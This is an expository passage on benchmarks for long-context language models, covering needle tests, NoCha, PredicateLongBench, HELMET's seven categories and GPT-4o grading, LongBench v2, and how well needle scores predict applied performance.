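The wording of the items matters too, at least for smaller models. Base models with up to 7 billion parameters did much better with items worded as RULER's magic numbers than as entries in spreadsheet cells, even though the underlying sequence was identical.

Some tests make state tracking more realistic. In *LEAPS* (2026), a model reads the original files of a software project and a series of later edits, then writes out three to five lines as they stand at the end. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses long transcripts with deliberate traps. Reading the whole transcript works well on recall benchmarks, but here the best score with that method was 0.277 out of 1, by GPT-5.4-Nano. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.149 with the transcript and 0.363 with StateMem,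 a program that keeps an explicit record of the current state. These are small models, so their low scores are weak evidence about the leading ones. The full transcript contained everything the models needed, so the gain from StateMem suggests that they had trouble working out which facts still held.

### Claims about whole novels

Synthetic tasks are easy to score but unlike most reading. For the NoCha benchmark, introduced in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) had readers of 67 recent English novels write 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims about the books, one true and one false. In a pair about *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy mystery, the true claim is that a character named Nusis can't work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, despite her skills. The false claim is that she uses her skills to work it out. Using recent novels makes it less likely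 that a model learned the plots from reviews and summaries in its training data.

The model gets the whole book and one claim at a time. NoCha pairs each true claim with a false one and gives credit only if the model judges both correctly. A model that answered "true" every time would judge half of the individual claims correctly but get no pairs right. Random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right. GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, got 55.8%.

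The most useful result for judging needle tests is that the models did much better on pairs of claims that could be settled by finding a single sentence than on those that required reasoning about the entire book, which made up the largest share. The input was a full novel in both cases. Karpinska and colleagues also found that models often gave inaccurate explanations for claims they had labeled correctly, so even the pair score may overstate how well they understood the books. The models did worse on speculative fiction with elaborate invented worlds, where general knowledge is less help. All the models in the study are now more than two years old, and newer ones may do much better.

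### What makes a task hard

Novels differ from random word lists in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference causes a model to fail. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) changed one property of a simple search task at a time. The input is a list of about 26,000 made-up words (128K tokens). In the easier version, the model has to find five consecutive words that each match a given pattern, such as starting with certain letters. In the harder version, it has to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order.

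The table shows the percentage of correct answers with reasoning set to high and replies limited to 16,000 tokens. Each figure comes from 100 prompts.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find five words that match patterns | 87 | 95 | 93 |
| Find all such runs (there is only one) | 99 | 93 | 59 |
| Same, with many partial matches added | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Find five words in alphabetical order | 97 | 62 | 43 |
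| Find the longest alphabetical run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Find five in order, with eight near misses scattered | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Same, with the near misses next to the answer | 98 | 70 | 64 |

(All of Opus's failures in the top row were refusals to answer, so its apparent improvement in the next row isn't real.)

Comparing neighboring words is harder for these models than checking each word separately. This may be partly because they have to reject so many candidates. A shuffled list of 26,000 words contains, by chance, nearly 700 runs of exactly four words in alphabetical order. Finding the longest run is harder still, because the model has to check the whole list while keeping track of the longest run so far.

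The near misses are distractors, runs of five words with one pair in the wrong order. Scattering eight of them through the list brought all three models' scores close to zero. When Jain and Velingker put the same near misses beside the correct run, scores returned to at least their original level. They suggest that the cluster stands out as an unusual region, which helps the model find the right place.

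Scattered near misses lowered scores less in real documents, where the words keep their natural order. Opus fell from 61% to 49%, and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%. The collapse to almost zero may therefore be partly due to the random words, which give a model nothing else to help it keep its place. People also don't need to find alphabetical runs in documents. The results show which properties can make a search difficult, but not how often real work has those properties.

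### Long input or hard reasoning?

A model that fails on a long input might have failed on a short one too. To check, researchers can give it the same kind of task at a few thousand tokens. RULER includes this control, and its 4K-token results show that every model in the table could do the tasks when the text was short. But Hsieh and colleagues chose tasks that most models could manage at that length, and left out harder versions on which models did much worse even with short inputs. Their results therefore show that length can hurt performance, but not how much of a typical failure comes from length.

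In most of these tasks, a longer input also means more work. Each extra message in the spam example has to be classified, and each extra line in a StateBench item is another change to follow. When Gao and colleagues made an input 32 times longer with harmless filler, which adds tokens but almost no work, Llama 3.1 8B lost only two points. Jain and Velingker instead kept the input at 128K tokens and used shorter words to fit 60,000 of them. GPT-5.4's score on the alphabetical task fell from 92% to 10%, even when it was allowed a much longer reply. Both results suggest that the number of things a model has to check matters more than the number of tokens, although they come from very different models and tasks.

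StateBench provides a more controlled test of swaps, training small models from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 changes, a few thousand tokens at most. Transformers, the design behind most of today's language models, learned to handle written-once and overwritten values at those lengths but got worse on longer sequences. They never fully learned swaps, even at the training lengths. Recurrent models, which update a running memory as they read, mastered swaps at the training lengths and failed only on longer sequences. So for transformers, swaps are hard even in short texts, while the trouble with simpler changes comes from length. However, these models had only 275 million parameters, and a large model that can reason step by step before answering may get around the limitation.

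Many models ran out of output space while reasoning step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no answer to 64% of the spam-style questions at 256K tokens because it reached its output limit before it finished reasoning. A higher reasoning setting helped GPT-5-nano on short inputs but made little difference beyond 64K tokens. Jain and Velingker also found that hitting the output limit was the main cause of failure. Raising GPT-5.4's limit from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens improved its score on the alphabetical task from 62% to 92%, but its scores on the harder variants stayed lower.

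Some models left many questions unanswered. At 256K tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of Bertsch and colleagues' questions and got 44.5% of those right, or 37% of the total. GPT-5.2, a later model, attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right, or 17% of the total. GPT-5.2 does very well on MRCR, OpenAI's harder relative of the needle test, in which a model has to reproduce, say, the second poem about a certain topic from a long conversation. Its low score here is mostly due to the questions it didn't attempt, and a different prompt might improve it a great deal.

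If the amount of work is the problem, a program could divide it up by asking a model to label each message separately and then adding up the labels itself. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that this would probably solve their spam-style questions. Conversations are much harder to divide up, because the meaning of a line can depend on something a player said an hour earlier. The researchers gave GPT-5 a search tool and the ability to run code, and let it take up to five steps to answer questions about the *Critical Role* transcripts. On single episodes, it scored 16 points lower than when it read the whole transcript.

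## How HELMET tests many uses of a long input

Each test in the previous section isolates one difficulty, such as counting, following a chain or keeping track of changes. People who put long texts into a model also want to know how well it does practical tasks, such as answering from search results, citing sources or writing a summary. Holistic evaluation scores a model on many kinds of long-input task and compares the results. HELMET is a well-documented example. Yen and colleagues built it mostly from existing datasets, which they sorted into seven categories, and used it to test 59 models on inputs of 8K to 128K tokens.

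### The seven categories

In the RAG category, the model gets a question and many Wikipedia passages, only one or two of which contain the answer. Some of the questions come from the Natural Questions dataset. The model replies in a few words and gets credit if the reply contains the expected answer.

Generation with citations also starts from a question and a set of passages, but the model writes a longer answer and cites a supporting passage by number after each statement. For example, "When did the US break away from England?" has two defensible answers, 1776 for the Declaration of Independence and 1783 for the peace treaty, so a full answer gives both dates with a citation for each. The score depends on whether the facts are right and the cited passages support them.

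For passage re-ranking, the model reads a search query and a numbered list of passages, then returns the numbers of the ten most relevant, best first. Human assessors have already graded how relevant each passage is. HELMET compares the two with a standard measure called NDCG@10. In its common form,

DCG = Σᵢ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i from 1 to 10

where gᵢ is the grade of the passage that the model put in position i. NDCG is this sum divided by the sum for the best possible order. Suppose three passages have grades of 3, 2 and 1 and the rest have 0. A model that puts the grade-2 passage first, the grade-3 passage second, an irrelevant one third and the grade-1 passage fourth gets 2 + 1.89 + 0 + 0.43 = 4.32. The best order gives 4.76, so the score is 0.91. Mistakes near the top cost the most.

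Many-shot in-context learning means learning a task from hundreds or thousands of examples in the input. In one dataset, the examples are messages to a bank, each labeled as one of 77 kinds of request, such as asking why a new card hasn't arrived. The model must then label a new message.

The long-document questions are about whole books and film scripts, and some are multiple choice. For summarization, the model condenses either a novel or the many documents from a civil rights lawsuit.

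The last category, synthetic recall, includes three needle-like tasks from RULER and the JSON key-value task. In the JSON task, the model gets a long list of paired keys and values, all random strings of letters and digits, and has to return the value that matches a given key. Nelson Liu and colleagues used the task in their 2023 study of how models overlook the middle of an input, and Yen and colleagues extended it to longer inputs. At 128K tokens the list holds well over a thousand pairs that look alike, so the right one doesn't stand out the way a sentence about sandwiches does in essays about startups. But the question repeats the key exactly, so a model can still solve the task by matching text.

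| Category | Datasets | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| RAG | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA, HotpotQA | the expected answer appears in the reply |
| Generation with citations | ASQA, QAMPARI | correct facts and citations that support them |
| Passage re-ranking | MS MARCO | a ranking close to the human one |
| Many-shot in-context learning | TREC Coarse, TREC Fine, NLU, BANKING77, CLINC150 | the correct label |
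| Long-document questions | NarrativeQA and two sets from ∞Bench | depends on the dataset: GPT-4o's grade, word overlap or the correct choice |
| Summarization | Multi-LexSum and novels from ∞Bench | claims that match a reference summary, as checked by GPT-4o |
| Synthetic recall | JSON key-value and three RULER tasks | the expected strings appear in the reply |

### What a longer input contains

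HELMET's designers wanted to run the same task at several lengths, but a longer input means something different in each category.

For RAG, citations and re-ranking, the designers lengthen the input by adding passages. In the RAG tasks, they first work out how many passages fit in the chosen length. A retriever, a program that ranks passages by how closely they match a question, then picks the closest matches from Wikipedia, and the designers leave out any that contain the answer. They put the passage that does contain it at several depths. Hugging Face's *Introducing HELMET* (2025), an account by the project's developers, gives example settings for a Natural Questions run at 128K tokens, with 100 questions and about 1,000 passages for each.

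Using a retriever to choose distractors makes the test much more like real use than random passages would. In experiments by Gao, Chen and Huang, related passages hurt performance far more than unrelated filler. But a retriever ranks the best matches first, and the closest few dozen distractors already fit into an 8K input. The passages added to reach 128K come from further down the list and resemble the answer less and less. Because a few close distractors cause much of the harm, HELMET's RAG scores probably fall less with length than they would if every added passage were as misleading as the first few.

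The input also always contains the answer, whereas the search program in Banerjee and colleagues' news experiment usually missed at least one necessary fact. HELMET's RAG score therefore measures how well a model reads search results that include the answer, and a complete RAG system could do much worse.

In many-shot learning, a longer input holds more examples, which should make the task easier. If each labeled bank message takes about 30 tokens, an 8K input holds about 270 examples, or three or four for each of the 77 kinds of request, while a 128K input holds about 4,400, or 57 for each kind. A model that used all of them would score higher as the input grew, so even a flat score suggests that it is leaving much of the input unused.

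HELMET's book and lawsuit tasks use documents that are naturally far longer than 100K tokens, cut to the chosen length. If a question is about the end of a novel and the input stops after the first 32K tokens, the model can't answer it from the text. A longer input is harder to search, but it also makes more questions answerable. Scores on these tasks could therefore rise between 32K and 128K even if the model read no better, or worse, so comparing models at one length is safer than comparing one model across lengths. Hugging Face acknowledges that these two categories can't easily go beyond the length of the documents, while the designers can lengthen the others by adding passages or examples.

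### Number labels and worked examples

In the original bank dataset, each label is a short description of the request, such as "card arrival". A model could pick the right label by reading the descriptions, without learning anything from the examples. Yen and colleagues replaced the descriptions with numbers. If "card arrival" becomes 11, the model can learn what 11 means only from the messages with that label.

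This is a good way to check that a model is using its input, but it makes the task less realistic, since a bank that wanted a model to sort messages would tell it what the labels mean. It also leaves the category somewhat close to retrieval, because a model can do fairly well by finding the example most like the new message and copying its number.

Base models may continue a question instead of answering it. HELMET's prompts therefore include two example questions with answers, so that the natural continuation is an answer in the same form. In the Natural Questions settings, each example has only three passages, a tiny part of a 128K input, so the examples show the model what an answer looks like but don't demonstrate searching a long text.

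According to Hugging Face, the worked examples substantially improved base models' scores. The examples work for only some of HELMET's tasks, but they still gave developers of base models an alternative to perplexity and needle tests. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) used a broad set of such tasks to guide their training decisions in *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on HELMET.

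### Grading answers and summaries

A program can check whether a reply contains the right name, but it can't easily grade a summary. For years researchers used ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference written by a person. An accurate summary therefore scores badly if it uses different words, and an inaccurate one can score well by reusing the reference's phrases. Hugging Face reports that ROUGE scores didn't show differences between models or input lengths, while grades from a language model did.

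Yen and colleagues use GPT-4o as the judge. For open-ended questions about a book, GPT-4o sees the question, the reference answers and the reply, but not the book. It gives 0 or 1 for fluency and 0 to 3 for correctness, and the score is their product:

answer score = 100 × fluency × correctness / 3

For correctness, an answer gets 1 point if it is partly correct, 2 if it is correct but includes irrelevant material, and 3 if it is correct and relevant. If the reference answer is "the North Pole", the reply "They are headed for the North Pole" gets full marks.

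For summaries, GPT-4o first splits the reference summary into short claims. It then checks how many of them appear in the model's summary, which gives the recall R, and how many of the statements in the model's summary the reference supports, which gives the precision P. The score is

summary score = 100 × fluency × F1, where F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a summary covers 6 of the reference's 10 claims, so recall is 0.6. If the summary makes 8 statements and the reference supports 6 of them, precision is 0.75. F1 is then 0.9 / 1.35, or 0.67, and the score is 67 if the summary is fluent and 0 if it isn't. The fluency grade is meant to catch failures such as a model getting stuck and repeating one true sentence fifty times, which would have perfect precision. But a good summary can also score 0 if it hits the output limit in its last sentence.

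To check the judge, Yen and colleagues compared its decisions with human ones on a small sample. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of decisions on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if they decided independently at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On one of the two summarization datasets, kappa was 0.91 for precision and 0.76 for recall.

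We can convert these kappa values to agreement rates by assuming that the judge and the humans each accept 80% of claims. They would then agree on 68% of claims by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), so a kappa of 0.91 means they actually agreed on about 97%, and a kappa of 0.76 means about 92%. If the judge is wrong on 8% of claims and errs equally often in both directions, most of the errors cancel out in a model's average. If it always errs toward leniency, the average recall could be up to eight points too high. That wouldn't change the ranking if the judge were equally lenient with every model, but we can't tell from kappa whether it was.

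The kappa figures cover only claims in summaries, so they are little help in deciding whether to trust the 0–3 grades for answers about books. Even a perfect judge would compare a summary with one reference, not with the source. Two good readers of a 400-page novel would mention partly different events, and every true event missing from the reference lowers a summary's precision. GPT-4o, the judge, is also one of the models that HELMET evaluates. Models sometimes prefer their own writing, although a yes-or-no check on a single claim leaves less room for that than a request for an overall grade.

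### Why a small Llama beat Claude

HELMET's overall score is a macro-average, the plain mean of its seven category scores. At 128K tokens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38.4 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was then Anthropic's leading model, and the Llama was small enough to run on one graphics card. Few people who had used both would have said the Llama was better at reading long documents.

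A low score on HELMET can come from the form of a reply as well as its content. The scoring programs require passage numbers in re-ranking, a number as the label in many-shot learning, and citations in a particular format. A model that explains its choice, asks for clarification or declines to answer can get no credit, even if it has found the relevant text. Yen and colleagues include examples of Claude's failures in an appendix.

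Over seven categories, an average of 38.4 adds up to about 269 points and an average of 46.5 to about 326, a difference of 57. If Claude lost 57 points in a single category because of the format of its replies, that could account for the whole gap. A real weakness that lowered its score by about eight points in every category would produce the same average.

NoLiMa provides some independent evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was weak on long inputs, since the model scored lower than Llama 3.3 70B at 32K tokens. But a low score can be misleading, as it was when Claude 2.1 did badly on Kamradt's test until Anthropic wrote the start of its reply. HELMET gives models common prompts, which makes the comparison fair in one sense but favors models that happen to suit them. Format failures are a serious problem for a company that will feed replies straight into other software, but matter much less to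 one that can spend a day adjusting the prompt. The overall score doesn't separate these failures from others.

This result also weakens one of the main arguments for trusting the benchmark. Yen and colleagues write that HELMET ranks leading models more reliably and consistently than earlier benchmarks. They point out that on some of those, small models beat larger ones from the same family, such as Llama 3.1 8B beating Llama 3.1 70B. It's reasonable to be suspicious of such rankings, because they usually mean that the scores are noisy or that the test is too easy to separate the models.

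However, an expected ranking is weak evidence that a test measures the right thing. People's expectations come mostly from short-input benchmarks and general reputation, so a test of short questions could produce the same ranking. A long-input test is most useful when its ranking differs from the expected one because a generally strong model reads long documents badly. And if an unexpected ranking counts against the older benchmarks, then Claude's place below Llama 3.1 8B should count against HELMET. Stronger validation would compare the scores with something outside the benchmark, such as how many corrections lawyers make to each model's case summaries.

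### Familiar books, cost and equal weights

Many of HELMET's texts are old enough to be in the models' training data. NarrativeQA uses public-domain books, and Natural Questions draws on Wikipedia. A model may be able to answer a question about *Frankenstein* without using the copy in its input. Yang, Huang and colleagues describe such contamination as a general weakness of tests built from real-world tasks in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*. They add that the complexity of these tasks makes the results hard to interpret.

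HELMET partly guards against models answering from prior knowledge. The ∞Bench novels have their characters' names replaced, so a model can't rely on names it remembers, though it may still recognize a famous plot. Many-shot learning uses number labels and the JSON task uses random strings, which rule out prior knowledge in both. PopQA asks about obscure people and things, which models are less likely to know. These measures still don't show how many of a model's correct answers came from the input. A simple control would be to ask the same questions without the documents and count how many the model still gets right.

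A more practical objection is that HELMET takes a lot of computation to run. Asking 100 questions with a 128K-token prompt for each takes about 13 million tokens, and placing the answer at several depths multiplies that. HELMET has 21 datasets, and the four shorter lengths together need almost as many tokens as the longest. Hugging Face estimates that running the whole benchmark on a model with 70 billion parameters takes hundreds of GPU hours on a machine with eight large GPUs.

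HELMET's developers suggest two ways to reduce the work of evaluating a new model. One is to run only that model and compare it with their published results for 59 models, which works as long as its competitors are among them. The other is to use only the RAG and synthetic recall tasks during development, because they run quickly and their scores correlate reasonably well with those on the other realistic tasks. This is a sensible compromise for someone testing dozens of training runs, but it means that most of development tests only two retrieval categories, with summaries and citations tested only at the end.

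HELMET's macro-average is fairly arbitrary. Each category counts for a seventh of the score, however many datasets it has. MS MARCO is the only re-ranking dataset, so it determines 14.3% of the total, while each of the five many-shot datasets determines 2.9%. Three of the seven categories involve reading multiple retrieved passages. Synthetic recall, which most developers already report separately, counts as much as summarization.

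Suppose one model scores 95 on synthetic recall, 80 on many-shot learning and 30 on each of the other five categories, for an average of 46.4. Another scores 60 and 50 on the first two and 42 on each of the other five, for an average of 45.7. The first model ranks higher, but the second is the better choice for most users because it scores 12 points higher on answering from search results, citing, re-ranking, reading books and summarizing.

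Hugging Face recommends that developers look at each category separately, and the results support this. No model in the study came first in every category, and some categories, such as summarization and citations, showed little correlation with each other. The gap between open-weight and closed models was small on synthetic recall but grew on harder tasks such as citations. Even GPT-4o and Gemini did much worse at re-ranking as inputs got longer. But the project's website opens its results with a leaderboard of average scores across the seven categories, and readers in a hurry will probably see only those averages.

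### LongBench v2's approach

HELMET has no tasks on code, chat histories or spreadsheets. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024), from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, covers all three. It has 503 multiple-choice questions, collected from nearly 100 highly educated people in various professions. Each question has four possible answers and comes with a text of between 8,000 and 2 million words. The questions fall into six categories: single documents, multiple documents, long in-context learning, long dialogues, code repositories and structured data such as tables.

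The questions are also hard for human experts, who got 53.7% right with 15 minutes per question. The best model that answered directly got 50.1%, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, got 57.7%. Each score has a sampling error of about two points, so o1-preview's four-point lead over the experts could easily be due to chance. Guessing also inflates the scores. If a model answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses the rest, it gets k + (1 − k)/4 right, so a score of 57.7% implies that k is about 44%.

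Multiple choice solves several of HELMET's problems. Scoring needs no judge because answers either match or don't, and most models can reply with a letter. But this format can't test some important skills, such as writing a summary, which is much harder than picking the best of four. The options can also help a model by showing what to look for.

The two benchmarks also weight their tasks differently. LongBench v2's overall score is the share of all questions answered correctly, so larger categories count for more. *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark, lists the sizes of four categories:

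| Category | Questions | Median length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Long in-context learning | 81 | 71,000 |
| Long dialogues | 39 | 25,000 |
| Code repositories | 50 | 167,000 |
| Structured data | 33 | 49,000 |

The other 300 questions, about 60% of the total, are about single or multiple documents. Only 33 questions are about structured data, so a model could get them all wrong and lose less than seven points overall. Having so few questions also makes the structured-data score imprecise, with a margin of error of up to 17 points either way. Reading each category's score separately is the best way to use HELMET, but it works less well here.

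LongBench v2 also can't isolate the effect of length. Each question has its own text at its natural length, so long and short texts come with different questions. The median code repository is nearly seven times as long as the median dialogue, but a lower score on code could mean that the code questions are harder. HELMET, by contrast, can pair the same question with 50 passages or with 1,000.

Some of LongBench v2's texts are too long for many models. A text of 2 million words is well over 2 million tokens, more than twice what GPT-6.2 Astra accepts. The recommended procedure is to cut texts that don't fit, which may remove the passage that the question is about. Models with different context windows may then see different amounts of the same text, so a model with a larger window can score higher without being better at reading.

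## What a needle score predicts

Yen and colleagues ran a plain needle test on many of the models they evaluated with HELMET, so their results can show whether the simple test is a good substitute for the more demanding ones. People mostly use needle scores to predict which of two models, or two data recipes, will do better at real work, so the test needs to rank them correctly.

### Comparing two rankings

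Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two rankings of the same models agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. To compute it, replace each score with the model's rank on that test, then take the ordinary correlation of the ranks:

ρ = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σᵢ (bᵢ − b̄)² )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are model i's ranks on the two tests, and ā and b̄ are the average ranks. Only the order of the models matters, so a test scored out of 100 can agree perfectly with one on which no model scores above 60.

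Models with equal scores each get the average of the ranks they would have filled. In this invented example, three of five models tie at 100 on a needle test.

| Model | Needle score | Needle rank | Re-ranking score | Re-ranking rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 60 | 1 |
| B | 100 | 2 | 45 | 2 |
| C | 100 | 2 | 30 | 3 |
| D | 80 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| E | 40 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

A, B and C tie for places 1, 2 and 3 on the needle test, so each gets rank 2. The average rank is 3 on both tests. Relative to that average, the needle ranks are −1, −1, −1, 1 and 2, and the re-ranking ranks are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The products of the paired values add up to 8. The squares add up to 8 for the needle test and 10 for re-ranking, so ρ = 8/√(8 × 10) ≈ 0.89.

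The needle test never ranked a worse model above a better one here, but the correlation is below 1 because the top three models tied on it. Their order on the second test doesn't affect the correlation. If C were the best re-ranker and A the third best, the products would be 0, 1, 2, 1 and 4, which also add up to 8. So ρ would be 0.89 whether A was twice as good as C at re-ranking or half as good.

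Other kinds of tests have the same problem when they are too easy. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) compares benchmarks written by language models with benchmarks written by people. One of the machine-written tests was so easy that models scored nearly the same, and its ranking of them was odd, with a correlation of ρ = 0.75 with the human benchmark.

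### Correlations across 35 models

Yen and colleagues calculated the correlation ρ between scores on several synthetic tests and scores on HELMET's applied categories, using 35 instruction-tuned models and inputs of 128K tokens. The multi-key needle task in the table comes from RULER and places the right needle among others of the same form. The recall set is HELMET's synthetic recall category, which includes that task.

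| Test | Many-shot learning | Citations | Re-ranking | Long-document questions | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle test | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Multi-key needle | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| All of RULER | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Recall set | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| RAG | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

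If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a ρ of 0.68 would mean that, for two models picked at random, the one with the higher needle score would also do better on the applied task about 75% of the time. A ρ of 0.78 would raise that to about 79%, and chance alone would give 50%. So a needle score does help predict applied performance, and on average the best predictor in the table is only a little better.

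The differences are larger for some individual tasks. The needle test's correlation with ∞Bench's questions about novels was 0.63, compared with 0.81 for the multi-key needle task and 0.88 for HotpotQA. HotpotQA is one of HELMET's RAG datasets, and each question needs facts from two passages. Yen and colleagues found that most models scored either 100 or close to zero on the needle test, while scores on the other two tests were spread out.

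Many-shot learning correlates with the other six HELMET categories at only 0.34 to 0.61, while most of the others correlate with each other at 0.7 or more. At 128K tokens, GPT-4 scored 46.0 on it and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 28.1, while a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored 77.3. Yen and colleagues suggest that heavy instruction tuning may hurt a model's ability to pick up a task from examples. If so, the low correlations partly reflect how developers fine-tuned the models rather than how well the models read. Leaving out many-shot learning raises the average correlations to about 0.74 for the needle test, 0.82 for the recall set and 0.85 for RAG.

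Yen and colleagues also remark that more complex synthetic tasks tend to correlate better with applied ones. This is true of lookup tasks with lookalikes, but not of every complex task. RULER's variable tracking, where a model follows a chain of assignments, had an average correlation of only 0.55 with the applied tasks, worse than the plain needle test. The two word-counting tasks, which also require more than a single lookup, averaged 0.67 and 0.63, no better than the needle test.

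### Five models with a perfect score

The correlations are easier to interpret next to some of the scores behind them. These are results for seven instruction-tuned models at 128K tokens.

| Model | Needle test | Recall set | RAG | Re-ranking | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 99.9 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 90.7 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 7.5 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 100 | 90.0 | 57.3 | 14.6 | 3.1 |
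| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 95.2 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100 | 36.8 | 47.4 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 91.0 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2 57B | 36.0 | 5.9 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o both got a perfect needle score of 100, but Llama 3.1 8B did worse on the other tasks. It scored 59.5 on RAG, about 11 points behind GPT-4o. It scored 14.0 on re-ranking, less than a third of GPT-4o's score, and 2.9 on citations, about a fifteenth of GPT-4o's. Comparing models within a category is fairer than comparing one model's scores across categories, because the categories have different scales. The best RAG score in the table, for example, is only 71.1.

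The needle score also did not reflect how much worse the same model did on other tasks as its input grew. Llama 3.1 8B scored 100 on the needle test at every length from 8K to 128K tokens. Over that range, its re-ranking score fell from 67.0 to 14.0, its citation score from 36.3 to 2.9, and its RAG score from 70.8 to 59.5.

A harder lookup task can reveal weaknesses that a needle test misses. Qwen2 7B tied with GPT-4o on the needle test but scored 36.8 on the harder recall set, which fits its weak results elsewhere.

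### How far to trust the correlations

Ties could account for most of the difference between the needle test and the better predictors. If t of n models tie and a test otherwise ranks them perfectly, the highest correlation it can reach is

√( 1 − (t³ − t) / (n³ − n) )

For the five-model example, this gives √(1 − 24/120), or 0.89 again. Ties shrink an imperfect test's correlation by roughly the same factor. If 22 of the 35 models tied at 100, the factor would be 0.87, and an average correlation of 0.78 would fall to 0.68. The 22 is a guess, but it fits Yen and colleagues' observation that most models were at one extreme or the other.

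This suggests that the needle test's problem is more that it stops too early than that it measures the wrong ability. Either way, with 22 models tied, the test can't help someone choose between the two models in 231 of the 595 possible pairs.

Several weak models probably raised all the correlations. Llama 3 8B was designed for 8K-token inputs, and even after a change to the setting that controls how it encodes positions, it scored 4.3 or less in every HELMET category at 128K. Any two long-input tests will give such a model low scores, and a buyer would hardly need either test to rule it out. A buyer would compare the models that score 100 on the needle test, but among those ρ is undefined, because all the needle ranks are equal and the formula divides by zero.

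The 35 models aren't independent. Many are sizes or versions of Llama, Mistral, Phi-3 and Qwen, and developers reuse training data and methods within a family. With 35 independent models, a measured ρ of 0.63 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.36 to 0.80. If these models carry only as much information as 15 independent ones, the interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.87. Comparisons between tests are somewhat more reliable than these intervals suggest, since every test ran on the same models. The gap between 0.63 and 0.88 is probably real, but the gap between the recall set's 0.77 and RAG's 0.78 could easily be noise.

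General ability is a more serious problem. A developer with more computing power, better data and more careful fine-tuning will tend to produce a model that does better at everything, so two tests can correlate even if neither has much to do with the other. Statisticians deal with this by holding a third score fixed. Suppose needle scores and book-question scores correlate at 0.63, and each correlates at 0.7 with an exam of short questions. The correlation that remains for models of equal exam ability is

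(0.63 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.14 / 0.51 ≈ 0.27

The 0.7 is invented but not extreme. The more of the correlation comes from general ability, the less a needle score adds to what a buyer already knows from ordinary benchmarks.

As a quick check during development, RAG has a smaller advantage over the recall set than Yen and colleagues' scatter plots suggest. HotpotQA, which did well on novels, averages 0.73 across the applied categories, below the recall set, while Natural Questions averages 0.80. RAG's best results are with long-document questions, and both are question-answering tasks that usually call for short replies, so some of the 0.92 may come from the shared format. However, Yen and colleagues chose the recall set's four tasks partly because they correlated well with applied tasks in these same results, which tends to make the set's combined figure higher than it would be on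 a new group of models.

### Comparing close relatives

A cleaner way to remove the effect of general ability is to compare nearly identical models. *CoPE* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of a model that differ only in how they encode each token's position. One uses the standard method, which rotates parts of each token's internal representation at different speeds. Another deletes the slowest rotations, and the third, the paper's own method, fades them out gradually. All three were nearly perfect on needle tasks from 8K to 64K tokens, so developers choosing by needle score would have seen no reason to prefer any of them. But on HELMET's summarization tasks at 64K, the standard version scored 11.1, the one with deletions 6.9 and the one with fading 30.9. Li and colleagues had an interest in showing that their method was better, but not in finding that needle tests missed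 its advantage at those lengths.

A harder needle test can predict performance on more realistic benchmarks much better. In *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) hid random strings in long documents, each with its own question attached, and had models find a given string and answer its question. Scores ranged from 5% to 74%, so no model was close to the maximum. Across 11 models, scores on this test correlated strongly with the average of three more realistic benchmarks, including LongBench v2 (ρ = 0.95). For a version with near-identical strings, ρ was 0.94.

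This is good evidence against the idea that needle tests are inherently useless. But all 11 models belong to the Qwen family or started from a Qwen model, and they range from 7 to 32 billion parameters. Many of them rank in order of size. The 7B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 scored 16.5%, 27.75% and 37%, and the three DeepSeek-R1 models distilled into Qwen scored 5.25%, 37.5% and 58.25%. Answering the attached question also takes some reasoning, so the test measures more than retrieval. The ρ of 0.95 across these models may largely reflect the fact that bigger and better-trained Qwen models are better overall.

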